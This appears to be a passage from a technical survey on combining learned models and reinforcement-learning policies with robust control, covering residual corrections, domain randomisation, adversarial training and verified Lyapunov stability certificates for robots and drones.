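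The alternative is to choose a path on which the residual is small. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning*, leave the controller alone and optimise its reference path to minimise

∫ ( |d̂(x)|² + μ|u|² ) dt,

where d̂ is the learned residual and μ a weight on effort. They learn d̂ by simulating the controlled drone and adjusting the network until the simulated path matches the recorded one, so they never have to measure noisy accelerations. This helps when the task leaves some freedom in the path. A pole that something has just pushed offers little freedom.

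### Adding a learned term to the command

The other design, *residual reinforcement learning*, leaves the model alone. A trusted controller computes u_base, and a policy trained by trial and error adds a limited term:

u = u_base + Δ(x), with |Δ| ≤ Δ_max.

For the pole, with u_base = 2gz and a residual d, the equation becomes z' = −λz − (λ/g)(d + Δ). If training makes Δ close to −d, the error bound is ε/g, as before, where ε is now the largest value of |d + Δ|. But the control law does not ensure that Δ will be close to −d. If |d| is at most D, the guaranteed error bound before training is (D + Δ_max)/g, which is worse than with no learned term. When D and Δ_max are both 0.5 m/s², the bound is 0.102 rad instead of 0.051 rad. A badly trained term can also oppose the controller at full effort, which shrinks the range of z from which the motor can recover the pole from 0.255 to 0.204 rad.

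Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, add such a term to the Slotine–Li controller, an adaptive law for robot arms. The policy may add up to 10 Nm at each joint. They also train a Lyapunov function V, built as a quadratic form so that it is always positive. A formula then changes each torque as little as possible to make V fall at a set rate:

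τ = τ_raw − b · max(0, bᵀτ_raw − c)/|b|².

Here b measures how strongly the torques affect V, and c is the largest value of bᵀτ that still lets V fall fast enough. The simulated two-joint arm carried payloads of 0 to 1.5 kg. The table gives the root-mean-square tracking error in radians.

| Payload | Slotine–Li | With learned terms | Slotine–Li, 5× friction | With learned terms, 5× friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
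| 0 kg | 0.500 | 22.1 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| 0.2 kg | 0.418 | 3.60 | 0.400 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 kg | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.405 | 0.209 |
| 0.6 kg | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| 0.8 kg | 0.518 | 0.637 | 0.467 | 0.650 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.689 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 0.861 |

The learned terms halved the error at 0.4 kg but increased it in 13 of the 16 conditions tested. (For 0.2 kg with high friction, the paper's text gives 0.272, an improvement, but its table gives 0.917.) Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute the error of 22 rad, more than three full turns of a joint, to dividing by |b|² when b is close to zero, which turns numerical noise into large torques. Ignoring the formula for very small b reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

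In a separate test of the components at 0.4 kg with normal friction, the learned torque alone reduced the error by 5%, and adding the formula with the learned V raised the reduction to 41%. The part meant for safety therefore produced much of the improvement. With a safety margin for model error, the arm did worse than Slotine–Li alone. The arm has a motor at every joint, so an under-actuated plant would be harder to control.

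The follow-up by the same two researchers, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026), lets the policy set the trusted controller's gains instead of adding torque. The simulated friction has a hidden state that fades over time, and the policy compensates by reading a short window of recent motion. The gains that satisfy the Lyapunov condition form a region with flat faces, which makes the condition simple to enforce. With a single attention layer, the policy's tracking error was 12 percentage points lower than a deeper Transformer's when the friction's memory was short, and 19 points lower when the memory was about as long as the window. With long memory, the advantage disappeared, and 4 of 10 training runs either diverged or produced a policy that ignored the payload.

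### Discounting an uncertain correction

A learned model that updates during operation is sometimes badly wrong, especially at the start. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on a legged robot with an arm. A fixed walking policy keeps the robot upright. Above it, a *model predictive controller* repeatedly plans one second ahead and sends velocity commands to the legs and the arm. Its nominal model crudely describes how the body follows these commands, and an approximate Gaussian process, updated online, estimates the residual.

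The planner uses only a fraction η of the predicted correction μ̂:

η = max(0, 1 − r/m),

where m is the size of the prediction and r the size of its uncertainty, both in units of the usual scatter in the data. Suppose the learner estimates that the cart's motor falls short by 0.5 m/s², give or take 0.2. Then η = 0.6 and the planner allows for a shortfall of 0.3, the end of the range closest to zero. If the true shortfall lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the corrected model is never further from the truth than the nominal one. If the uncertainty exceeds the prediction, the planner ignores the correction. The price is that a perfect estimate of 0.5 still leaves an error of 0.2. The guarantee also needs an honest r, which again rests on an assumed smoothness bound.

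The second safeguard deals with pushes. A robot's motion while somebody shoves it is a poor guide to its normal behaviour, but a plain learner trains on that data anyway. Zhang and colleagues estimate the probability ρ that each new sample comes from unusual conditions, accounting for the learner's own uncertainty, and weight the sample by 1 − ρ. As ρ rises, the planner also shifts towards a cautious model that moves the arm to a safe pose and leaves the balancing to the walking policy.

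In simulation with two arms at three mounting positions each, the arm's tip was off by 4 to 10 cm with no learning, 4 to 6 cm with a plain online learner and 1 to 2 cm with the full method. After pushes of 100 N, the plain learner's predictions stayed wrong for a while, whereas the full method's error returned to 1 cm. On the real robot, pushes by hand moved the tip 40 to 54 cm before it came back. Zhang and colleagues ran the rival controllers only in simulation. Because the walking policy did the balancing, a bad correction would mostly have reduced the arm's accuracy.

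### How corrections go wrong

*Extrapolation.* A network's predictions can be badly wrong outside the range of its training data. Spectral normalisation keeps the output from changing abruptly, but a smooth prediction can still be wrong. Shi and colleagues had training data for vertical speeds up to 1 m/s and judged that the normalised network generalised to descents of 2 m/s because its output stayed smooth there. In operation, a gap between the predicted and measured residuals is a warning sign. Logging the network's inputs and comparing them with the training range often gives an earlier warning.

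A learned correction can conflict with the controller's integrator, which adds up past errors until it cancels a constant disturbance. Suppose the cart's integrator has settled at 0.5 m/s² to make up for friction, and the engineer switches on a network that supplies the same 0.5. The command is now 0.5 too strong, and z moves by up to about 0.05 rad in the opposite direction until the integrator unwinds. If the learned term also adapts to the tracking error, it acts as a second integrator on the same error. The two gains add, so the loop tolerates less delay. O'Connell and colleagues replaced the integrator with the learned term. If both are kept, the integrator's stored value should shrink towards zero after the correction is switched on. If it grows with the opposite sign, the two are working against each other.

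*Loss of delay margin.* A correction that varies with the state is extra feedback. If it adds a slope of k to the command 2gz, the total gain is κ = 2 + k/g in units of g, and the pole becomes unstable at a delay of

τ = arccos(1/κ) / (λ√(κ² − 1)).

This gives 0.19 s for κ = 2 and 0.11 s for κ = 4. A network can be accurate to 0.1 m/s² everywhere and still be much too steep. If its error ripples with a wavelength of 0.02 rad, the slope of the error reaches 31 m/s² per radian. Such a small ripple won't make the pole fall, but it will make the motor chatter and may set a flexible pole vibrating. As with the gains that failed with a motor lag, the problem doesn't appear in a simulation without the delay. To measure the margin, the engineer can add delay in software, a few milliseconds at a time, until the tethered pole starts to oscillate, first with the correction on and then with it off.

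*Data from another controller.* Suppose the motor delivers 20% less than the command, and every recorded command was a = 2gz. In these data, the shortfall of 0.2a is indistinguishable from a force of 3.9z, so a network with z as its only input fits them perfectly. Switching the correction on raises the command to 23.5z. The shortfall becomes 4.7z, but the network still predicts 3.9z, so its prediction is slightly wrong because the correction changed the controller. A bigger change to the controller causes a larger error. If the cart accelerates at 2 m/s² while z = 0 to return to its mark, the network predicts no shortfall, but the real one is 0.4 m/s².

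Guo and colleagues expect a residual learned under one controller to work with another if the residual depends only on the state and the reference path varies enough. They report that this holds for quadrotors as long as the network isn't too complicated. The motor's shortfall depends on the command, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini's certificate had the same problem when they moved to a seven-joint arm. The certificate, a Lyapunov function trained alongside one policy, kept overriding about 70% of the torques through nine changes of reward, and only retraining from scratch reduced this to 36%. To check whether a correction's predictions still hold under a new controller, one can run that controller briefly and compute the correction without applying it.

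### Design choices

- Correct the model when the engineer can measure or reconstruct the residual. The error is then visible before the correction acts, and the bound ε/α applies. A term added to the command suits a controller that the engineer can't open up. It should start at zero and have a tight limit, since the limit sets the worst case.
- Fit a few known functions by linear regression when physics suggests the form of the residual. Schoellig and colleagues note that this gives a set of possible coefficients, which a robust linear design can use directly. Airflow near the ground has no such simple form, and that speaks for a network with a limited slope.
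- Keep the network fixed for effects that repeat, such as the ground. Adapt a small number of coefficients for conditions that change, such as wind. Adapting the whole network in flight is slower, and its output is harder to predict.
- Set the slope limit from the measured delay margin. A tight limit blurs sharp changes such as a table edge, which costs some accuracy.
- Discount the correction if it learns online, and accept a somewhat larger error once it has learned well.
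- On a plant that falls in under a second, leave the balancing to a controller that works without the correction. If the network fails, the engineer can then switch it off without losing the plant.

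## Training a policy in simulation over a range of dynamics

Learned corrections need recordings from the real plant and a controller that already keeps it stable. For a new machine the engineer may have neither, and recordings rarely include the worst failures. The engineer can instead train the whole policy in a simulator before running the real plant, varying the simulated plant so that the policy doesn't depend on one set of equations.

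Reinforcement learning trains the policy. The simulator runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, each perhaps 10 s of balancing, and a reward function scores each time step, for example one point for an upright pole minus a penalty for effort. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make commands that scored better than expected more likely, and the process repeats. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Dropping a simulated pole does no damage, so the policy can fail millions of times during training.

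### Three objectives

Let ξ stand for whatever varies between simulated plants, such as the pole's length, and J(π, ξ) for the expected total reward of policy π on plant ξ. *Domain randomisation* draws ξ from a distribution p and maximises the average:

max over π of E_{ξ∼p}[ J(π, ξ) ].

*Adversarial training* aims at the worst plant or disturbance in a set Ξ:

max over π of min_{ξ∈Ξ} J(π, ξ).

A *history-dependent* policy keeps the average as its objective but also uses the last H measurements y and inputs u:

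max over π of E_{ξ∼p}[ J(π, ξ) ], with u_t = π(y_t, y_{t−1}, u_{t−1}, …, y_{t−H}, u_{t−H}).

Maximizing the expected score gives good typical performance but allows rare disasters. Suppose one policy scores 100 on 97% of simulated poles and drops the rest for a score of 0, while another scores 95 on every pole. The expected objective ranks the first policy higher, 97 to 95. The worst-case objective ranks the second higher, and optimizing it guarantees a minimum score over Ξ if training really finds the worst case. A history-dependent policy can behave differently on different plants. Since it can also ignore the history, the best such policy has an average score at least as high as the best policy without memory.

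Averaging is stricter in linear-quadratic theory, where the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise even a small share of the sampled plants (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*). Reinforcement learning with 10 s episodes lacks this protection, because dropping the pole loses only a finite number of points. A large penalty for falling restores part of the protection.

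None of these methods proves stability by itself. The score is an estimate from sampled episodes, training may stop at a poor policy, and the real plant may lie outside the simulated family. Schoellig and colleagues note that model-free reinforcement learning doesn't model its estimation errors explicitly, so it gives no error bound that a stability proof could use. A proof requires a separate step, such as searching for states that violate a Lyapunov condition and training on them.

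### Domain randomisation step by step

1. Measure what can be measured, and set the simulator's nominal values to match.
2. List what remains uncertain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the common choices: masses and inertias, friction and contact, actuator strength and delay, sensor noise and delay, and outside disturbances.
3. Give each parameter a range, and exclude combinations that can't occur together.
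4. Draw new parameters for each episode and train. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, found for linear plants that drawing new plants at every update gives better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed set.
5. Start with narrow ranges and widen each one when the policy reaches a target score. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this curriculum as automatic domain randomisation.
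6. Test on parameter values left out of training, and report each group of conditions separately as well as the average.

Suppose the engineer randomises the pole's length from 0.5 to 1.5 m, which covers growth rates from 4.4 down to 2.6 per second, and the policy is a = k₁θ + k₂θ'. The earlier conditions for a motor with lag T, k₁ > g and k₂ > T·k₁, do not depend on the pole's length. With k₁ = 60 and k₂ = 6, the policy could therefore balance thousands of poles without a failure in a simulator without lag, but it would drop every one of them on a real cart with a lag of 0.15 s, because the training never varied the lag. Varying the lag from 0 to 0.2 s in the simulation would have exposed the problem.

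Varying the dynamics over even a narrow range can help if the right parameters are varied. *GzDRL* (2026) trained quadrotors to balance an inverted pendulum in simulation, with and without random changes of up to 10% in mass, inertia and motor time constants. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied dynamics, the policy trained on fixed parameters had an average reward of 440, and the randomised policy had 643. During training, the randomised policy's reward was 7% lower than the fixed-parameter policy's.

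The data should determine the width of the ranges. In an example from Fujinami and colleagues, the plant is x_next = 1.05x + u and the estimate of the growth factor is 1.01. With a heavy penalty on control effort, the state of the real plant still grows by 0.8% per step under the gain that is optimal for the estimate. A design that covers a range of growth factors, including the real one, avoids this.

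Fujinami and colleagues recommend sampling plants uniformly from the confidence region estimated from the data, whose width shrinks as 1/√N after N experiments. They prove that the excess control cost then falls at the best possible rate as N grows. In simulations of a linear plant, randomised and worst-case designs both needed fewer experiments to stabilise it than a design that treated the estimated model as exact. With more data, the randomised design caught up with that design, while the worst-case design still performed worse. The proofs assume that the real plant belongs to the family being fitted, so they don't cover plants outside it, although engineers often use randomisation for those plants.

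### The disturbance as an opponent

Random disturbances rarely produce the worst case. If the error in the cart's acceleration is redrawn every 20 ms as either +0.5 or −0.5 m/s², the errors mostly cancel under a = 2gz, and the typical size of z is 0.009 rad. An opponent that always pushes the same way at 0.5 m/s² moves z by 0.051 rad.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) trains such an opponent for a simulated 4.9 kg aircraft that follows a looping path in wind. The adversary is a neural network that receives the tracking error and changes the aircraft's six aerodynamic coefficients. Its reward is the negative of the controller's. Each iteration updates the controller with the adversary fixed, then the adversary with the controller fixed.

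Flight data determine how large the opponent's changes can be and how quickly they can happen. Without these limits, the opponent would create a plant that no controller could handle. For example, an opponent that can accelerate the cart at 3 m/s² could cancel the motor completely.

Marquis and colleagues trained the comparison policies with random changes under the same limits. They trained four policies of each kind and flew each one 1,000 times against an adversary trained on a different controller.

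| Changes during training | Iterations | Mean path error | Maximum path error, averaged over flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

In simulation, adversarial training gave the best policies after 500 iterations but the worst after 100, probably because the controller had to learn to fly while the opponent was already interfering. The benefit was larger for the maximum error than for the mean, as expected from an objective that targets worst cases.

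A learned opponent can also miss the worst disturbance. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) tested several kinds of policy under worst-case disturbances within the allowed limits. Policies with a robust stability condition built into the network stayed stable, while adversarially trained policies went unstable or did much worse.

### Policies with memory

Some families of plants have no single memoryless linear controller. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example

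x_next = a·x + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1.

The feedback u = kx stabilises a plant only if |a + k| < 1, and no k satisfies this for both values of a. But u = −0.21 × (previous x) stabilises both plants, and the state shrinks by about 15% per step. This feedback works because the current state is roughly a times the previous one, so the two states together determine the sign of a.

They also trained linear policies on ten simulated pendulums whose mass and length each lay between 0.5 and 5. Across that range, the effect of a given torque varies by a factor of up to 1,000. Their algorithm starts with a memoryless policy and adds one time step of memory whenever progress stalls. The cost fell substantially only once the policy used five time steps. No linear policy, however long its memory, can handle a plant whose input has an unknown sign. A nonlinear policy could apply one input, observe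 which way the state moved and choose the sign accordingly.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021) bounds the gap between a policy trained with domain randomisation and the best policy for the real plant. Its theory also gives memory an important role. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a cart-pole study, found no such bound that did not assume a finite set of actions. The 2025 result by Fujinami and colleagues allows continuous inputs, but only for linear plants.

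### A quadrotor with a weak rotor

*MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a quadrotor policy that estimates changes in the drone from its recent motion. The task is to fly a 330 g drone, which can produce thrust of 3.5 times its weight, through a series of waypoints as fast as possible. In the fault experiments, one rotor loses part of its maximum thrust, and the policy receives no signal about which rotor is affected or how much thrust it has lost.

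An *encoder*, a small neural network, works alongside the policy:

1. At every step the drone stores a record of its observation, its command, the reward and the next observation.
2. The encoder turns each record into an uncertain estimate of a six-number code. Multiplying these estimates together gives a combined estimate, which sharpens as records accumulate.
3. The policy receives the code together with the current observation.

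During training, the encoder learns codes that help predict the drone's next change in position and its next reward. Zhou and colleagues trained on losses of 10% to 50%, in steps of 10%, in each of the four rotors, and simulated 4,096 drones for each of the 20 cases. Training took 53 minutes on one graphics card. In flight, the networks' weights stay fixed and only the code changes.

They compared the policy with two others that had the same network design, reward and amount of training. One trained only on an undamaged drone, and the other used domain randomisation over losses of 0 to 50%, without an encoder. The table shows success rates over 100 random simulated tracks.

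| Policy | 30% loss | 45% loss | 60% loss (outside the training range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the undamaged drone only | 69% | 11% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | above 96% | above 96% | 31% |
| With encoder | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | above 70% |

Within the training range, randomisation alone kept the drone flying. The encoder mainly improved speed in that range, and it improved survival at 60% loss. The 11% at 45% loss came from the policy that had never trained on a fault, so it is evidence for randomisation and not specifically for the encoder.

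In a level hover without spinning, all four rotors must push equally, and each uses 1/3.5 = 29% of its maximum thrust. A rotor that has lost 60% of its thrust can still provide its share, but the most thrust the drone can produce with all four rotors pushing equally falls from 3.5 to 1.4 times its weight. Hovering this way becomes impossible at a loss of 71%, and complete rotor failure is a different control problem. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a specialist for 60% loss, so it isn't clear how close 70% is to the best possible rate.

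Zhou and colleagues also flew the real drone with a smaller propeller on one rotor, which cut that rotor's thrust at hover by about 30%, 45% or 70%, depending on the propeller. The policy completed both test tracks in each condition without further training. However, they made only a few flights and did not test another policy on the hardware for comparison. The fault was also present from take-off, so the flights did not test a rotor weakening in mid-flight, when the encoder's store would still contain records of the healthy drone. During training the store holds 256 records, or about 2.6 s at 100 per second, which is a long time for a system that falls in one second. The mass experiments came closer to testing a mid-flight change, because magnets were attached while the drone hovered, but hovering leaves time to adapt.

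### When a sensor reports the fault

An aircraft that measures the positions of its control surfaces doesn't need to infer a fault from its motion. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) gave simulated policies a list of numbers encoding whether each aileron or the rudder is stuck, and at what position, and asked how a network should use that list.

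The plain design adds the numbers to the policy's inputs. The alternative feeds them to a second network, a hypernetwork, which adjusts the policy network. One version (FiLM) scales and shifts the signals inside the policy network, and another (LoRA) makes limited changes to its weights. All the policies trained with surfaces stuck at one of five positions. In the tests, the surfaces also stuck at positions in between or fluttered, jumping to a new position every 0.2 to 1 s for up to 10 s.

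With a stuck rudder, the largest path error in any test was 37 m for the plain design and about 22 m for the alternatives. With a fluttering rudder, the largest error was 160 m for the plain design, 27 m for FiLM and 30 m for LoRA. The policies had the same information and trained on the same faults, but they behaved very differently on a fault outside training.

The results also depended on details whose effects would be hard to predict. Using the hypernetwork in the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward roughly halved the FiLM policy's errors but roughly doubled those of one LoRA policy. LoRA worked at sizes 32 and 64 but became unstable at size 48. The errors above come from the best policy of each design, so an engineer who trains once may do worse.

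### A humanoid on a gym mat

Randomisation can only produce dynamics that the simulator can express. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a simulated robot's parameters has the same effect as keeping them fixed and adding a joint torque that depends on the robot's state. The simulator's equations limit the forms this torque can take. If the simulator has only rigid joints, for example, no choice of masses and friction values will make them springy.

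A small, untrained neural network therefore generated the extra torque. Its weights were random and changed every episode, so each episode had a different state-dependent disturbance of up to 50 Nm per joint. Half of the 4,096 simulated robots trained without this disturbance so that the policy would also learn to walk normally. Apart from the disturbance, training varied only the command delay, by up to 10 ms.

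The robot, TOCABI, is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. Cha and colleagues compared their method with ordinary randomisation of nine kinds of parameter, including friction and masses varied by 40%, and with *random force injection*, which adds random torques that don't depend on the state.

| Test | Parameter randomisation | Random force injection | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with parameters in the randomised range (simulation) | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
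| Success with ranges 10% wider (simulation) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Speed with springy joints, target 0.8 m/s (simulation) | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Training runs that fell on soft, rough ground (simulation) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Real robot on a 6 cm gym mat | every training run fell | some fell | none fell |

On a laboratory floor, policies from all three methods transferred to the real robot and tracked speed about equally well, so nobody could have predicted the falls on the mat from the floor test. The simulated comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the parameter-randomised policy reached only 0.42 m/s against a target of 0.8 m/s even before the joints became springy. The mat was only 2 m long, about 5 s of walking at the commanded speed.

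The pole suggests why training with random forces can protect against an effect that the simulation leaves out, such as lag. To a first approximation, a lag T reduces the effective damping gain from k₂ to k₂ − T·k₁. A random force that opposes the damping pushes the learner towards a larger k₂, so the policy also tolerates more lag.

### The case against wide ranges

One objection is that training over a wide range of dynamics makes policies cautious. Zhou and colleagues measured this with drones of different masses on a track with a sharp turn, comparing a randomised policy trained on masses from 250 to 500 g with specialists each trained on a single mass.

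| Mass | Specialist | Domain randomisation | With encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 g | 1.54 s | 2.63 s | 1.56 s |
| 330 g | 1.67 s | 2.53 s | 1.67 s |
| 440 g | 1.78 s | 1.85 s | 1.79 s |
| 550 g | 2.12 s | 3.07 s | 2.13 s |

The randomised policy used high throttle less often on the light drone, apparently because the same commands had to be safe on a heavy one. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off: a wider distribution covers larger model errors but makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative. It adds a model-based controller to the training to reduce this problem. The encoder is a good solution for plants that leave it enough time to adapt. Measuring the mass and narrowing the range takes less work.

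The performance lost to caution depends on which parameter is randomised. Randomising the pole's length from 0.5 to 1.5 m loses very little, because one pair of gains balances every pole in that range. Randomising the motor lag over a wide range loses more, because k₂ > T·k₁ has to hold for the longest lag T, and a larger k₂ also amplifies sensor noise. On an unstable plant this loss is usually worth accepting, since a slow response is less harmful than a fall.

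The more serious objection is that training covers only the variation its designers thought of. The unvaried lag and the springy joints both support this objection. The 60% thrust loss shows that a policy can go somewhat beyond its training range, but training already included a milder form of that fault. Another reply is to keep learning after deployment. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, adapt a learned model of a walking robot to its actual conditions and train the policy on that model. They report that the robot walked with a payload of 80% of its weight and on an oiled floor. This approach needs data from the new conditions, which a robot that falls at the first step can't collect. A safety filter in the training loop can limit the damage, but the filter's own model may be wrong.

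A practical compromise is to randomise effects instead of causes. Designers would not know to simulate the cart's hidden protection circuit, but they could simulate a sudden drop in the force driving the cart, which would also cover a failing battery or a slipping wheel. Training with such drops at random moments would favour policies that stay in states where even the weakened motor can keep the pole from falling.

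## Proving where a learned policy is stable

A policy trained in simulation still needs a separate proof of stability. For a neural policy, this proof usually requires a Lyapunov function V, which is often a second neural network, and a program that checks that V decreases over time throughout a region of states, not just at sampled states.

### The condition on a sublevel set

A digital controller acts in steps, so the condition compares V before and after a step. Let f(x) be the state one step after x under the policy, and let B be a box of states around the target. The candidate region is a *sublevel set* of V, meaning the states in the box where V lies below a threshold ρ:

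S = { x ∈ B : V(x) < ρ }.

Suppose V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and every x in S satisfies

V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and f(x) ∈ B

for some κ between 0 and 1. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, so the plant approaches the target and never leaves S on the way. The requirement f(x) ∈ B matters where a wall of the box cuts through the sublevel set, because a step through the wall would land where nobody has checked anything.

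Verification programs work on boxes, but the shape of S depends on V. Yang and colleagues therefore check a condition over all of B: at each x, either V falls and the next state stays in B, or V(x) is at least ρ. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout B and then took the largest sublevel set that fitted inside it. For a point in the plane that moves by x_next = x + 0.1u, with u = −x, V = |x|² and a square for B, the older method certifies the circle inscribed in the square, while the newer one certifies the whole square, whose area is 27% larger. The older condition must also hold in the corners of the box, where the policy may be unable to stabilize the system. On a planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues found violations of the older condition throughout training.

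They build V so that it is positive whatever the weights are, for example as

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x̄)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x̄)‖₁,

where x̄ is the target, φ is a network, R is a trained matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Only the decrease then needs a proof.

### Training the policy and its certificate together

A neural policy has no ready-made Lyapunov function V, so researchers train the two together. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) does this with an exact checker. Its networks use ReLU-type units, which in their simplest form output max(y, 0). Each unit is either on or off, so a solver for mixed-integer programs (optimisation with some yes-or-no variables) can find the worst violation of the Lyapunov conditions anywhere in the box. The plant's equations had to be in the same form for the solver, so Dai and colleagues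 replaced the plant with a neural network that approximates it, and their proofs hold for that network.

Yang and colleagues kept the expensive check for the end and used a cheap search during training:

1. Pick a small box B, and set ρ from the smallest value of V on its walls.
2. Start from many random states in B and follow the gradient towards larger violations, returning to B whenever a step leaves it.
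3. Add the states found to the training set, and adjust the policy and V to reduce the violations there. An extra term in the loss rewards low values of V at chosen states, so that S grows to include them. Without this term, training could satisfy the condition by making V large everywhere, which would leave S almost empty.
4. Repeat until the search finds no violations, then enlarge B.
5. Run the verifier on the finished networks, and find by bisection the largest ρ that passes.

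Skipping the final verification step leaves a test result instead of a proof. In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) train policies for plants with a measured parameter that changes over time, such as a rocket that loses mass as it burns fuel. Their candidate region contains the states where V stays below ρ for every value of the parameter. Current verifiers don't directly support this kind of condition, so the team searched for violations instead, and about 1% of a million adversarial samples in the region broke the decrease condition. All of the million runs they simulated from the region converged, but every run used the same parameter path. The policies are probably stable along that path, but the violations mean that V is not a valid certificate.

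### Bounding a network over a box

The standard tool for the last step is α,β-CROWN. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how it works. It treats the policy, the plant's equations and V as one long chain of simple operations, and replaces each nonlinear operation with a straight line above it and another below it. For a ReLU unit whose input y ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0,

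α·y ≤ max(y, 0) ≤ u(y − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α from 0 to 1.

If y can't change sign, the unit is already linear and needs no approximation. Tangent and secant lines bound sines. For a product xy, expanding (x − ℓ_x)(y − ℓ_y) ≥ 0 gives a linear lower bound. The program substitutes these bounds backwards from the output until it has a linear function of the state that lies below the quantity to be proved positive. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is easy to compute.

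The pole offers an example small enough to do by hand. Suppose training has produced this policy for the unstable coordinate z, with the mirror image for negative z:

a/g = 2.5z − 2.5·max(z − 0.1, 0) + 0.7·max(z − 0.2, 0).

The command rises steeply, stays flat between z = 0.1 and 0.2, and reaches the motor's limit at z = 0.28. With V = z², the earlier equation for z gives V' = −2λz·m(z), where

m(z) = a/g − z = 1.5z − 2.5·max(z − 0.1, 0) + 0.7·max(z − 0.2, 0).

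V falls wherever this margin m is positive. The task is to prove that it is positive for every z from 0.02 to 0.28.

Plain interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. The first term is at least 0.03, the second can subtract up to 0.45, and the third adds at least 0, so m ≥ −0.42, which proves nothing. Bound propagation keeps the dependence on z. The first unit is at most 0.692(z − 0.02) and the second is at least 0, so

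m ≥ 0.035 − 0.231z ≥ −0.030.

The bound is much closer but still negative, and no other choice of α for the second unit makes it positive over the whole range. The program then splits the range in two, which is called *branch-and-bound*, and bounds each half:

- From 0.02 to 0.15, the second unit is always off and the first is at most 0.385(z − 0.02). This gives m ≥ 0.019 + 0.538z ≥ 0.030.
- From 0.15 to 0.28, the first unit is always on and equals z − 0.1. With α = 1, the second is at least z − 0.2. This gives m ≥ 0.11 − 0.3z ≥ 0.026.

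Both bounds are positive, so the proof for that range is complete. Below 0.02 both units are off and m = 1.5z exactly. The target generally needs a separate argument like this because the margin shrinks to zero there, so no box containing it can pass a strict test. The certified region is |z| < 0.28, compared with 0.306 for the best possible controller.

The second half passes with α = 1 and fails with α = 0. The α in the tool's name refers to tuning such slopes automatically, and the β refers to a method that splits on whether a unit is on or off. A graphics card can compute bounds for tens of thousands of boxes at once. A run ends when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when it runs out of time. If it runs out of time, the condition may be false or the bounds may just be too loose.

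The proof also depends on the verification code being correct. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier certificate for a small vertical take-off aircraft had failed to check parts of the box. After this was corrected, the original training method no longer worked.

### Training on the bounds themselves

Searching for counterexamples corrects the networks at individual states but doesn't tighten the linear bounds, so the final check can take hours even if the condition is true. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on boxes instead of individual states, and penalises the computed bound on the violation in each box. Training can use this penalty because the bound is a differentiable function of the weights. In the example, training would have started from the bound of −0.030 and changed the policy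 or V until the bound itself became positive.

After each pass through the data, Shi and colleagues split every box that still fails, in the direction that reduces the loss most. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. The verifier can then start from these boxes instead of splitting from scratch.

The table compares regions and checking times with those of earlier methods. The earlier cart-pole result comes from a method that used a mixed-integer solver, and the other earlier results come from Yang and colleagues. The share is the fraction of the box B that the new region fills.

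| Plant | Dimensions | Earlier region | Certified training | Share of the box | Earlier check | New check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 187 | 458 | 79% | 25 s | 2.2 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.037 | 1.35 | 8% | 2.2 min | 2.7 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 54.39 | 1% | 1.1 h | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, partial sensing | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

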